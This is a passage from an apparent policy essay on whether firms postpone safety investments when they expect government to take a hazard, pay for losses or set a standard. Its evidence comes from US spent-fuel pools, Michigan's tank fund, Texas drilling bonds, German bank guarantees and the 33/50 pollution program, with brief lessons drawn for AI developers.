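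Suppose a reactor unloads 20 tons of spent fuel a year into a pool that holds 100 tons. Operators normally keep enough space free to unload the entire core in an emergency, so if the core weighs 80 tons, the pool has room for only one year's spent fuel. Racks that hold five times as much raise the pool's capacity to 500 tons, of which 420 are usable, and the operator gains twenty years. This was very attractive to a company that expected the government to start taking its fuel in 1998, but it was still not enough for a reactor with a 40-year license.

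Operators then turned to dry casks, which need no pumps. After fuel has cooled in a pool for several years, operators seal it in metal containers filled with inert gas and stand these on a concrete pad or inside concrete shielding. In 1998 only about 1,000 tons were in dry storage, by Holt's account, but by July 2004 the country had 30 separate storage installations, nearly all of them dry. Operators mostly used casks to make room for newly unloaded fuel, so the pools stayed crowded.

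The expected repository also led other people to oppose private storage. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, opponents feared that making longer storage easy would reduce the pressure on the government to build a repository, and that the temporary stores would become permanent. Several cask proposals met strong state and local opposition. None had failed outright by 1998, but one plant had to accept a tight limit. An expected government solution can thus hold back private safety work even when the firm wants to go ahead.

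### How dangerous are the dense pools?

If a pool loses its water, the metal tubes around recently unloaded fuel can heat up and catch fire in air. The fire can spread to older fuel and release large amounts of radioactive cesium. Dense racks make cooling harder because less air can flow between the fuel assemblies.

In 1979 Peach told Congress that operators could expand their pools up to four times without appreciable hazard. But in a 2003 article in *Science & Global Security*, Robert Alvarez and colleagues argued that a fire in a densely packed pool could contaminate land even more severely than the Chernobyl accident did. They proposed moving fuel to casks after about five years and returning the pools to open racks, at a cost of $3.5 billion to $7 billion. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the analysis was far too pessimistic.

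The National Academies committee took a position between the two. It agreed that terrorists who drained a pool could start a spreading fire. But it recommended cheaper measures first, such as surrounding the hottest assemblies with older, cooler ones and installing water sprays.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the commission studied what a severe earthquake would do to the pool of a US reactor of similar design. It estimated the chance of a radioactive release at about one in ten million per year or less. In 2014 the commissioners declined to require plants to move fuel to casks faster because they judged the benefit too small for the cost. A second National Academies committee objected in 2016 that the commission had left sabotage out of its analysis.

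That omission could determine whether the casks are worth buying. Suppose 100 pools operate for 40 years, each with a one in ten million chance of a fire per year, and a fire would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $400 million, far less than the $3.5 billion it would cost to prevent it with casks. If the risk of sabotage makes a fire fifty times more likely, the expected harm is $20 billion and the casks are well worth the money. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how often someone will attack a pool, though engineers can estimate how one will respond to an earthquake.

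### How much of this was deferral?

The small pools are weaker evidence about government than they first appear, because their designers were mainly counting on a private reprocessing industry. The government also had a role, since the Atomic Energy Commission had developed the reprocessing methods and a federal repository was supposed to take the leftover waste. But the companies would probably have built the same pools if they had trusted reprocessing firms and expected nothing from the government.

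After 1982 the operators relied on government for permanent disposal, but they had little choice, because Congress had made it a federal job and required them to pay a fee for it. It would therefore be unfair to say that they put off building a repository of their own. Companies did try to build central storage sites. A group of utilities applied to build one in Utah, and other companies later obtained federal licenses for sites in Texas and New Mexico, but both states opposed them, according to the EFI Foundation's *U.S. Spent Nuclear Fuel Policy* (2024).

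Operators could choose how much old fuel to leave in the pools, and waiting to move it made financial sense. If the department had started collecting fuel in 1998, casks bought a few years earlier might have been useful only briefly. But operators also had other reasons to wait. Dry storage was still new in the mid-1980s, casks could provoke local opposition, and the regulator considered densely packed pools safe. Federal law also capped what operators would owe after an accident. General indifference to safety is a less convincing explanation, since the industry set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

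The government's failure to take the waste changed the incentives again. GAO found that the damages it paid mostly reimbursed operators for moving fuel from pools to dry storage. Because this public money covered a precaution rather than harm from an accident, it made the precaution cheaper. It probably helped less if an operator wanted to reduce the amount of fuel in a pool purely for safety, because the operator would have had to show that the government's delay had caused the expense.

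No one can say how much safer the plants would have been if operators had not expected the government to take their waste, because every US operator faced the same federal deadline and there is no group to compare them with. Designers did give newer plants larger pools, which suggests that they adjusted once prompt removal looked less likely. But a larger pool is not necessarily safer, because an operator could fill it with dense racks too, which would put more fuel in one place.

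### Finland made the companies build it

Finnish law makes the companies that produce nuclear waste responsible for disposing of it. The power companies TVO (60%) and Fortum (40%) own Posiva, which built the Onkalo repository in bedrock more than 400 meters down. On October 22, 2026, Finland gave Posiva the world's first license to operate such a facility. Posiva says it has worked on the project for more than 40 years, and outsiders estimate the cost at about €1 billion, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026). Posiva still has to finish testing before it can bury any fuel.

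Fortum's predecessor sent spent fuel from its Loviisa plant to the Soviet Union and later Russia. In 1994 Finland passed a law to end these exports, and the next year the company and TVO founded Posiva. This is only one company, but the timing matches what the theory of deferral would predict.

Disposal in Finland was slow even though the companies were responsible for it. The authorities extended the deadline for the safety review three times, partly because Posiva changed its design during the review, according to *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, a statement by the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK. Finnish fuel also still spends 20 to 50 years in pools before burial, as OKDiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* reported.

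Finland also had an easier task. Onkalo is designed for 6,500 tons of spent fuel from five reactors, while the United States already has about fifteen times as much. The Finnish government also had a role. It licensed the site and will take ownership of the fuel once Posiva has sealed the repository. Making the companies responsible probably helped, but we cannot tell how much from one small country.

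### How far does this carry over to AI?

The utilities had much better grounds for relying on government than AI developers have. They had a signed contract that set a date for the government to take their waste, and they could sue when the government missed that date. A developer that postpones testing because it expects a federal institute to take over has no such contract. If the institute never opens, nobody will reimburse the developer or the people its model has harmed.

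Some AI safety measures are also easier to add later than a bigger spent-fuel pool. A developer can often add a new filter within weeks to a model it runs on its own servers. It cannot do this once it has published the model's weights, because others may have kept copies. The nuclear case is therefore most relevant to decisions a developer cannot reverse.

Competition probably makes waiting more tempting for AI developers than it was for the utilities. Most utilities then were regulated companies that recovered their costs through electricity rates, and they would not have lost customers to a rival by building a bigger spent-fuel pool.

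A physical limit also forced nuclear operators to act. Once a pool was full, the operator had to find more space or eventually shut down the reactor. An AI developer that puts off alignment research can keep releasing models, and may not discover how much work it has missed until one causes harm.

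## What happened when public money covered leaks and bank losses?

Nuclear operators expected the government to take a hazard away, while American gas station owners kept their underground fuel tanks and expected their state to pay if the tanks leaked. The gas station case offers better evidence because one state stopped paying in 1995 while its neighbors continued.

### A hundred dollars a tank

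Before 1990, nearly all underground fuel tanks had a single wall of bare steel, which rusts. Leaking fuel can reach drinking water, and cleaning up a large leak can cost more than a small station will ever earn. In 1988, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules requiring tank owners to show they could pay for leaks, generally with $1 million of coverage. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, and station owners protested that the rules would ruin them. Most states responded by creating assurance funds, which pay to clean up leaks and often compensate neighbors.

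Motorists paid for most of this through a fuel tax, typically about one cent a gallon. Owners usually paid about $100 per tank each year. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, point out that this fee was the same for new and rusting tanks, whether or not the station had leaked before. An owner who replaced an old tank got nothing back from the fund.

The funds could refuse to pay owners who had broken the federal standards for tanks, but some hesitated to do so. William Foskett, an EPA official, told Yin and colleagues that owners and state legislators tended to see the money as an entitlement. Refusing to pay would also have left the fuel in the ground, so the funds faced a small, local version of the Samaritan's dilemma.

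### Michigan closes its fund

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. Indiana set its tax high enough to keep its fund solvent. Illinois ran short in the mid-1990s and raised its fuel tax. Michigan declared its fund insolvent in 1992, fixed it temporarily, and declared it insolvent again in the spring of 1995. According to EPA's *State Funds In Transition* (1997), the state accepted no claims submitted after June 29, 1995. Owners then had to arrange their own cover, and most bought private insurance.

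Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. At Zurich, one of the largest, base premiums in 2004 started at $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and were ten times as high, $1,850, for a single-walled tank that had been in the ground for over 35 years. A past leak added 10% to 20%. Some tanks were close to uninsurable. When EPA compared quotes from three insurers for a station with three unprotected steel tanks from 1975, one declined to cover it and another quoted $5,610 a year.

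These prices were large enough to change an owner's decision. For example, an owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them now instead of next year. Doing the $100,000 job a year early would cost about $2,700, mostly in interest, so it makes sense to replace the tanks now. An owner covered by a public fund would face the same cost but save nothing in fees, so waiting would be cheaper.

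A corrosion-proof, double-walled tank cost roughly $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic one, but it saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting the later savings.

### More than 3,000 leaks avoided

Yin and colleagues compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using state records on about 236,000 tanks. Their design avoids self-selection, which spoils many studies of insurance. For example, an earlier study of Kansas banks found that members of a state deposit insurance scheme failed more often than other banks, but it could not establish whether insurance had made the members reckless or reckless banks had chosen to join. Tank owners did not sort themselves in this way, because the public funds were so cheap that nearly every owner used them, and after June 1995 no owner in Michigan could make a new claim.

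The table gives the average number of leaks reported each year for every 100 sites, including sites that had closed. It leaves out 1995, when the rules changed halfway through the year.

| | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −3.95 |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −2.42 |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −1.77 |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until December 1998 to upgrade or close their old tanks. But Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. The difference with Indiana was larger. Michigan had about 26,000 sites, so the Illinois comparison implies roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At the average clean-up cost of $125,000 that Yin and colleagues took from GAO, Michigan avoided about $400 million in clean-up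 costs.

The size of the effect depends on the choice of scale, as in the invented example of northern and southern chemical plants. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 sites without the policy change. The switch to private insurance would then have prevented about 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200 and saved about $250 million. This lower estimate is still large, and it may be closer to the truth because Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks and so had more room to improve.

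The $400 million is also not a net saving, because it leaves out what owners spent on new tanks and any harm to people's health from polluted water. The average cost may also be somewhat high for this period, since small leaks typically cost $60,000 to $100,000 to clean up in the early to mid-1990s, though bad ones cost far more.

### Closing the worst sites

The share of gas stations still operating fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan between 1990 and 2003, compared with 57 in Illinois and 59 in Indiana. Michigan therefore did not reduce its leaks by driving more stations out of business than the other two states did.

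Yin and colleagues found that about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan, but only from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. The other half came from stations that eventually closed, because Michigan's owners shut their leakier stations and did so sooner. Closed stations account for about three quarters of Michigan's extra improvement over Indiana, although Indiana's records are less reliable.

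So half of the benefit came from firms giving up a dangerous activity. A barely profitable station with 30-year-old tanks could stay open as long as the public paid for its leaks, but it stopped making money once an insurer charged for the risk.

The timing of the closures also suggests that owners with public cover waited until the law forced them to act. In Illinois and Indiana, the number of operating sites dropped abruptly in 1999, just after the federal deadline for upgrading old tanks. Michigan had no such drop, so most of its substandard sites had already closed or upgraded.

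At the Michigan stations that stayed open, the average number of tanks fell from 3.6 to 3.1. The number of tanks more than 20 years old held steady at about one per station, while it rose 31% in Illinois and 15% in Indiana. Nobody collected systematic records of what owners spent on rust protection or how often they tested their pipes, so Yin and colleagues had to infer greater care from the leaks and the ages of the tanks.

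### Could owners have hidden their leaks?

The records include only leaks that someone reported or an inspector found. A privately insured owner has a new reason not to report a leak, because doing so raises the next premium. If Michigan's owners started hiding leaks in 1995, the state's record would have improved even if just as many tanks were leaking.

Yin and colleagues doubted that this happened on a large scale. Federal law set a penalty of $11,000 for each day an owner failed to report a suspected leak. Michigan inspected 30% to 40% of its tanks every year and required an examination whenever an owner removed a tank. Buyers also normally test the soil before buying a station. An insured owner who reported promptly could expect the insurer to pay for most of the clean-up.

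EPA (2011) examined 25 private tank policies and found that 22 excluded losses caused by failing to comply with environmental laws. Policies also usually excluded leaks that began before a set date. In a small Michigan survey from 2009, ten owners said their insurer had paid their claim in full, seven said it had refused to pay anything, and three said it had refused part of the claim. Only 62 of the 556 owners and operators who received the survey replied, so these proportions are weak evidence. But an owner who has heard of refused claims may well try to deal with a leak quietly. One insurer told EPA that some owners clean up on their own until the costs rise sharply.

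Concealment could explain the whole result only if Michigan owners hid more than a third of their leaks for eight years, on top of whatever owners in Illinois were hiding. If Michigan's true leak rate had fallen only as much as Illinois's, it would have been 4.09 per 100 sites after 1995, not the recorded 2.56. Some extra concealment is plausible, but not that much, given how often someone eventually digs up or tests a site.

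### A rush before the deadline

Owners may also have hurried to report leaks while the fund was still paying. North Carolina's environment agency, whose state fund was also overdrawn, expected a spike in claims if it set a closing date (North Carolina DEQ, 2005). Owners often find a leak only when they remove a tank, perhaps years after the leak began, so they have some control over when they find it. By 1993, Michigan's legislature had already decided to phase out its fund by the end of 1998. If owners went looking for old leaks in 1993 and 1994, that made the years before the change look worse and the years after look better.

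Leaving out 1995 removes the final rush to report leaks, but not an earlier one. The best argument against a rush as the explanation is how long the improvement lasted. A rush should lower reports for only a year or two afterward, but Michigan, which reported more leaks per site than Illinois every year through 1995, reported fewer in most years from then until 2003.

Early warning could also have had the opposite effect. An owner who expected to need private insurance by 1998 might have replaced an old tank in 1994. That would have lowered Michigan's leak rate before the switch and hidden part of the switch's benefit.

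Enforcement may also have helped in Michigan. EPA reported that the state banned suppliers from delivering fuel to any tank with a "Red Tag", which marked it as breaking the regulations. This was a severe penalty because a station without fuel earns nothing. If Michigan enforced its rules more strictly than its neighbors after 1995, some of the improvement came from enforcement rather than insurance prices.

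Missing installation dates make all the leak rates somewhat uncertain. The dates were missing for 14% of tanks in Michigan, 53% in Illinois and 64% in Indiana. This does not affect the count of leaks, but Yin and colleagues had to estimate how many sites existed in a given year and how many were operating. They assumed that tanks with missing dates were about as old as similar tanks with recorded dates. That seems reasonable for Illinois, where a database administrator said that staff might not have processed the missing information yet. It is doubtful for Indiana, where the recorded dates came disproportionately from newer tanks.

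The main weakness is that only one state changed its policy. Other events in Michigan in the mid-1990s could have contributed, and comparing it with two neighboring states cannot rule them all out. Yin and colleagues called for repeating the comparison in the nine states that had since closed their funds. Even so, the evidence fits together well, because leaks fell, old tanks went out of service, and the leakiest stations closed early, all as one would expect from the insurers' prices.

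### Old leaks still need cleaning up

Private insurance did much less for existing pollution, because insurers do not want to pay for leaks that started before they sold the policy. Michigan later had about 8,500 leak sites where clean-up was not complete, among the most in the country. A member of the state's clean-up advisory board, writing in Corp! Magazine's *Michigan Underground Storage Tank Cleanup Fund Signed Into Law*, partly blamed the lack of a public fund.

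Public funds did not guarantee quick clean-ups either. In 2005, North Carolina's DEQ was directing clean-up work at only 153 of its 2,680 high-risk sites, because the legislature had limited such orders to what the fund could soon repay. After Michigan's fund became insolvent, some contractors who had finished clean-ups came close to bankruptcy and began to place legal claims on the tank owners' property. The state eventually borrowed money to pay.

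### Texas makes small drillers put up money

Michigan removed a public payer, while Texas changed the incentives of oil and gas firms by preventing them from using bankruptcy to avoid liability. A small driller that polluted groundwater or abandoned its wells had been judgment-proof, because it could go out of business without paying for the damage. The state often had to plug the abandoned wells, but the driller's owners would have lost no more if nobody had plugged them.

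In 2001 Texas adopted a requirement that firms post a bond, a sum that the state can claim if the firm fails to meet its obligations. Before that, many firms could pay a small annual fee instead. A firm could cover all its wells with one bond of $25,000 if it had up to 10 wells, $50,000 if it had up to 99, and $250,000 if it had more. Small firms therefore bore the heaviest burden per well. A firm with 10 wells had to guarantee $2,500 for each, and a firm with 1,000 wells only $250.

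Most firms would buy the bond from a surety company, which pays the state if the driller does not. Because its own money is at stake, the surety has reason to check the driller's finances and record before it agrees. A weak firm may have to pay more or hand over collateral.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used Texas records to study the requirement's effects. An earlier version of the paper reported that about 5% of producers left the industry soon after the requirement took effect, most of them small firms with poor environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 5% on average, while the largest 20%, which produced most of the oil, did not change their output. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater, improved sharply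 among small firms.

This matches the theory of firms that cannot pay in full. A large company already had far more than $250,000 to lose, so the bond added nothing to its incentives. For a small firm, the risk of losing $25,000 could decide whether it looked after its wells or abandoned them. That bond was probably less than the cost of plugging ten wells, but it was enough to change behavior.

The improvement came partly from greater care and partly, as in Michigan, from the worst firms leaving. Texas provides good evidence that making firms put their own money at risk reduces harm, but it cannot show what happens when a public fund closes, because the state did not withdraw any cover that drillers had been counting on.

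### German savings banks lose their guarantee

Local governments in Germany guaranteed the debts of savings banks, so anyone who lent money to a savings bank could expect repayment even if the bank had made terrible loans. The banks did not pay more for the guarantee when they took more risk. Private banks complained to the European Commission that this was an unfair subsidy, and in July 2001 Germany agreed to end the guarantees for new debt from July 2005.

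In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) compared savings banks with German banks that had never had the guarantee. They found that the savings banks made their lending safer by cutting off their riskiest borrowers. In a working-paper version, they reported that the average loan shrank by 17.2% and interest rates on loans rose by 0.46 percentage points, which would add about €460 a year to the interest on a €100,000 loan. The comparison banks did not change in the same way.

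The loss of credit for risky borrowers is the most informative of these results, because smaller loans and higher interest rates could simply mean that the savings banks' own borrowing had become more expensive and they passed on the cost. Their borrowing had become more expensive at least in the bond market, where investors demanded higher yields on savings banks' bonds right after the announcement. This shows that investors had been counting on the guarantee.

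Körner and Schnabel (2013) reached the opposite conclusion in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*. They found that savings banks took more risk after losing the guarantee, and explained this by a loss of charter value, which is what a bank's future profits are worth to it as long as it stays in business. The guarantee had let savings banks borrow cheaply, so losing it lowered the value of their future profits and left them with less to lose by failing.

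An invented example shows how both effects can arise. Suppose a bank could earn an extra €4 million a year by making riskier loans, but this would raise its chance of failing by 2 percentage points.

- With the guarantee, the bank's future is worth €150 million. The added chance of failure costs it €3 million, so the riskier loans leave it €1 million better off. Its lenders do not object because the government will repay them.
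- Without the guarantee, the bank's future is worth only €50 million, and the added chance of failure costs it €1 million. If its lenders pay no attention, the riskier loans now leave it €3 million better off.
- If its lenders do pay attention, and would lose €200 million in a failure, they demand another €4 million in interest. The riskier loans then leave the bank €1 million worse off.

Ending a guarantee therefore makes a bank safer only if someone else starts charging it for risk. The savings banks' bondholders did, as the higher yields show, but ordinary depositors had little reason to, partly because savings banks protect one another from failure. Gropp and colleagues also found that savings banks moved away from the kinds of debt whose price responds most to risk, which would have weakened the pressure to lend safely over time.

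The two studies are harder to reconcile as measurements of the same banks, and their disagreement remains unresolved. The change in who could borrow directly supports the finding of safer lending, and charter value alone would not predict that change. But the finding of greater risk is a reason not to assume that withdrawing public support must make firms more careful, because a firm that public support has kept profitable may have less reason to protect its future once that support is gone.

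### Four years' notice

The Landesbanken, large regional banks owned mostly by German states and savings banks, lost the same guarantees on the same dates. The 2001 agreement gave them time by letting them issue guaranteed debt until July 2005, and the guarantee lasted until the debt matured if it matured by the end of 2015. Without that time, one might expect them to have become more careful, because they relied much more on big investors than the savings banks did.

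During those four years, the Landesbanken were in the worst position in the example above. They knew they would be less profitable in the future, but investors who bought their guaranteed bonds still had no reason to care about risk. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) found that the Landesbanken lent to riskier borrowers after 2001. The increase in risk was greatest at the banks that stood to lose the most future profit. The Landesbanken also took on more exposure to short-term debt backed by mortgages and other loans, a market that collapsed in 2007.

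Some of the losses that followed were very large. Sachsen LB needed a rescue in August 2007, and in 2008 the state of Bavaria put €10 billion into BayernLB. The four-year notice was not the only cause, since many banks that had never had a guarantee made similar mistakes. The rescues also show that people can still expect help after a legal guarantee ends. By 2008 the states had no duty to cover the banks' new debts, but they still had strong reasons not to let the banks fail.

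Michigan originally planned to phase out its tank fund in stages. Private insurance was to cover the top $200,000 of the required $1 million from April 1995, and $800,000 by 1998. The fund's insolvency ended the plan, so how owners would have responded is unknown. But each owner would have been dealing with an insurer from the start of the phase-out, whereas the Landesbanken could raise fully guaranteed money until the last day of their transition period.

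### Who pays first, and at what price

After 1995, Michigan's tank owners still had to hold the same amount of coverage, but a dangerous tank now cost more to cover than a safe one. In Texas, the state still plugged abandoned wells, but the driller or its surety company lost money first. Firms' conduct seems to depend less on whether they have coverage than on what they pay for it and how much they lose before it begins.

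A public fund can apply the same principles. In Maine, owners paid a deductible, the part of a claim that the fund does not cover, and its size depended on how well the tank met standards for design and leak monitoring (Maine Legislature, 1998). Texas's own tank fund normally had a deductible of $10,000. Before the fund closed, it doubled that amount for each of three assessment and cleanup deadlines an owner missed, so an owner who missed all three faced a deductible of $80,000. In Washington, private insurers sold the policies and handled the claims, and the state paid whatever exceeded $75,000.

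Michigan eventually returned to public cover, creating a new fund in December 2014. Michigan Legislature's *Underground Storage Tanks* (2015) explains that owners had to pay the first $50,000 of each claim, though an owner with fewer than eight tanks could reduce this to $15,000 by paying $500 a tank each year. The law also barred payment for leaks caused by deliberate violations. These terms give owners more to lose than the typical $100 fee did, although the new fee still does not depend on the tank's condition.

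Idaho's fund charged a low, flat price of $25 a tank and relied on inspection rather than price. Owners had to pass a leak test before they could join, and the fund inspected every site at least once a year and could drop owners who flagrantly ignored the rules. New York's fund cleaned up leaks only when owners could not or would not, and then tried to recover the money from them. Nobody has compared these designs as carefully as Yin and colleagues compared Michigan with its neighbors, so the designs' effect on leaks is uncertain.

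Public funds remain popular. As of January 2025, 36 states, including Michigan, had one that covered new leaks, according to EPA's *State Financial Assurance Funds*. Station owners notice a higher premium much more than drivers notice a cent on a gallon of fuel, which helps explain the funds' popularity.

The evidence from tanks applies only partly to AI. Insurers could charge for risk because they had records of thousands of leaks, and nobody has comparable records for frontier AI. Making a developer pay the first part of any loss is easier, because nobody has to judge how careful the developer was. But that amount has to be large compared with the cost of taking care. A $50,000 deductible matters to the owner of a gas station, while a frontier developer could spend that much on computing power in minutes.

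## Do firms that expect an official standard act early or wait?

A firm that expects an official standard is mainly counting on government for instructions, whereas a gas station owner with public cover counted on the state for money. The firm may wait for those instructions so that it doesn't build the wrong thing, or it may act early in the hope of preventing a strict rule or influencing its content. Researchers have found both reactions. Firms have the most reason to wait when nobody knows what the standard will require, and the most reason to act early when a rule is likely but they can still affect it.

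### What a firm saves by waiting

Suppose a safeguard costs 100 and an official standard is due in two years. The standard has an even chance of requiring a different design, which would cost another 100. A firm that builds now pays 150 on average, while one that waits pays 100 but goes two years without the safeguard. A firm will therefore wait if the harm it bears in those two years is below 50.

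If the chance of a mismatch falls to 10%, building now costs 110 on average, and the firm waits only if the harm is below 10. More generally, it waits if

h < p·R,

where h is the harm it bears while waiting, p is the chance of a mismatch and R is the cost of redoing the work. The product p·R is the value of waiting. Vague standards therefore delay investment more than clear ones because they raise p. Easy repairs have the opposite effect. If the firm could adapt its first design for 20 instead of 100, an even chance of a mismatch would justify waiting only if the harm was below 10.

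This calculation includes only harm to the firm itself. If the missing safeguard causes harm of 200 over the two years and the firm bears 30 of it, the firm waits. Waiting leaves the firm 20 better off on average, while other people bear the remaining 170 of harm.

A firm that waits for a standard can lose more if the authorities postpone it. Suppose building a safeguard before the standard arrives adds an expected 50 in building costs, while going without the safeguard causes the firm harm of 20 a year. If the firm expects the standard in two years, it waits, because the harm of 40 is less than 50. After two years, the authorities postpone the standard by another two years, and the firm waits again for the same reason. By the time the standard arrives, the firm has borne harm of 80 to avoid an expected 50 in extra building costs. Had it known at the start that the standard would take four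 years, it would have built the safeguard immediately.

A firm can often start part of the work before the standard is issued. Suppose 70 of the 100 goes to things any plausible standard would require, such as finding out how often the product fails, and 30 goes to details that could turn out wrong. Postponing the 70 saves no rework, so only the 30 is worth postponing, for an expected saving of 15.

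### Power companies under uncertain policy

In *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (2013), Kira Fabrizio studied US states that required utilities to get part of their power from renewable sources. A wind farm takes many years to pay for itself, so investors need to believe that such a requirement will last. Some of these states had passed laws opening their electricity markets to competition and then reversed them. Fabrizio found that the requirements produced less new investment in those states than in the others.

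Fabrizio's result suggests that firms judge a new rule partly by what happened to earlier ones. But the states with reversals may have differed in other ways. California, for example, had also been through a power crisis. Investors there were worried about losing a reward, whereas a firm that builds a safeguard early worries about having to build it twice.

*Regulatory Uncertainty* (Volker Hoffmann, Thomas Trautmann and Jens Hamprecht, 2009) describes German power companies that invested even though the future rules of the European Union's emissions trading system were unclear. Their motives were to secure resources before competitors did, to use resources they already had, and to relieve outside pressure. These case studies show that uncertainty doesn't always stop investment, but they don't show how often firms invest despite it.

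### Acting early to prevent a law

A firm may also do safety work voluntarily so that people will not demand a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled this behavior for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Their working-paper version (1998) also quoted a newspaper report about six large Wall Street firms that agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives sales to head off legal restrictions.

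In the model, firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes time and money, because they have to learn about the problem, find one another, agree on a strategy and lobby. If they campaign, the firms lobby against them and the government sets a requirement.

An invented example shows how firms can prevent the campaign. Measure clean-up in points, and suppose that a campaign would win a law requiring 100 points if the firms had done nothing. The campaign costs citizens as much as 30 points are worth to them, so they would gain 70. It might seem that the firms could avoid the law by volunteering 70 points. They need to offer more, because voluntary clean-up reduces what the law would add by less than one for one. If each voluntary point reduces the law's addition by 0.8 points, firms that volunteer v points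 would end up at 100 + 0.2v after a campaign. Citizens stay out of politics only if

v ≥ 100 + 0.2v − 30,

which means that the firms must volunteer at least 87.5 points.

| Cost of a campaign to citizens (points) | Voluntary clean-up needed to prevent it (points) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 118.75 |
| 30 | 87.5 |
| 60 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 |

If a campaign costs 100 points, citizens will never start one, so the firms do nothing. If it costs 5, the firms would have to do more than the law would have required to prevent one, so they wait for the law unless acting early would save them a lot on lobbying. Voluntary work is therefore most likely when a law is a real threat but still hard to obtain. Maxwell and colleagues warned that subsidizing citizens' campaigns could backfire by making a law so easy to obtain that firms stop acting voluntarily.

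In the model's main case, both sides gain when firms prevent a campaign, because neither has to pay for the fight. But political contests in the model produce weaker rules than would be best for society, and voluntary clean-up can fall even further short.

The model also assumes that firms cannot undo their voluntary clean-up, for instance because they have built it into their equipment. A company can much more easily rewrite a voluntary safety policy, such as the frameworks that frontier developers have published, so citizens who understand this have less reason to be satisfied with one.

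Firms that want to prevent a law by cleaning up voluntarily also face a free-rider problem, because each would prefer the others to pay. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms can prevent a law in more situations if they coordinate, and argued that antitrust policy should let them coordinate on clean-up. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so each may realize that its own conduct could decide whether legislators act.

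Some firms may act early because they want a strict rule. A company that can cut pollution cheaply may do so early, hoping to persuade the government to require the same of competitors, for whom it is more expensive.

### The fear of setting a new minimum

Volunteering can also increase the total requirement firms face. If the firms in the example volunteer 50 points and citizens campaign anyway, the total comes to 110 points instead of 100. Firms that expect a law whatever they do therefore have a reason to volunteer less.

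A new safeguard can also raise the legal minimum by showing what is possible. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), for example, bans providers from marketing AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the law's introduction, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. If one company invents a much better filter, regulators could then expect more from every provider, including the inventor.

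An inventor's reaction to such a rule depends on costs. A company that can run the new filter cheaply may welcome a requirement that burdens its competitors, but one that would struggle to apply the filter to all its products may prefer not to develop it, or not to tell anyone how well it works.

### Toxic chemicals and the 33/50 program

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on US factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which they described as unregulated. Total releases still fell by 40% from 1987 to 1992. Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat of a law in each state by the share of residents who belonged to two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States where this share was higher had lower releases per dollar of industrial output.

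Environmentalists may prefer to live in clean states. To allow for this, Maxwell and colleagues predicted each state's environmental group membership from characteristics such as education and voting. This solves the problem only if those characteristics are not linked to pollution in any other way. That is doubtful, because states with more graduates may also have newer factories.

Publicity is another possible explanation. Federal law had just begun to require factories to report their toxic releases. When the government first published the figures in 1989, the companies listed lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day, according to a study that Maxwell and colleagues cite. Firms may have cut releases to reassure investors as much as to prevent a law.

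In 1991, EPA launched a voluntary program for the same 17 chemicals. The program, called 33/50, aimed to cut releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008) reported in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* that 1,294 of the 10,167 invited firms joined, and that these included many of the biggest polluters and accounted for 58.8% of releases in 1990. Members had to file a plan, but EPA could not punish them for missing their targets.

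Between 1990 and 1996, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59.3% among members and 42.9% among other firms, while reported releases of other toxic chemicals fell by 25.3%. The program may not have caused all of this decline, because an international treaty was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals and firms that joined might have cut their pollution anyway. The 1988 baseline also let EPA count reductions that firms had made before the program existed.

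Studies that tried to correct for these problems disagree. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that membership significantly reduced releases by chemical companies from 1991 to 1993. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) argued that the effect vanished after allowing for changes over time that affected all firms. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, looked at individual factories because a company could join without enrolling all of them. They again found that members cut releases faster.

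Innes and Sam studied why firms joined in a sample of 325 manufacturers, about half of which were members. A firm that had faced an enforcement action under existing air pollution law in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Members apparently hoped inspectors would treat them more gently, although EPA had said they would not.

Innes and Sam also found some support for the theory that firms joined the program to prevent new rules. When Sierra Club membership in the states where a firm operated was 1% higher, the firm's chance of joining was 1.4% to 2.4% higher. This relationship appears only after adjusting for other differences between firms. Before adjustment, average Sierra Club membership was slightly lower for firms that joined. The program is therefore better evidence that firms respond to current inspectors than that they respond to possible future laws.

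### A rule that never came

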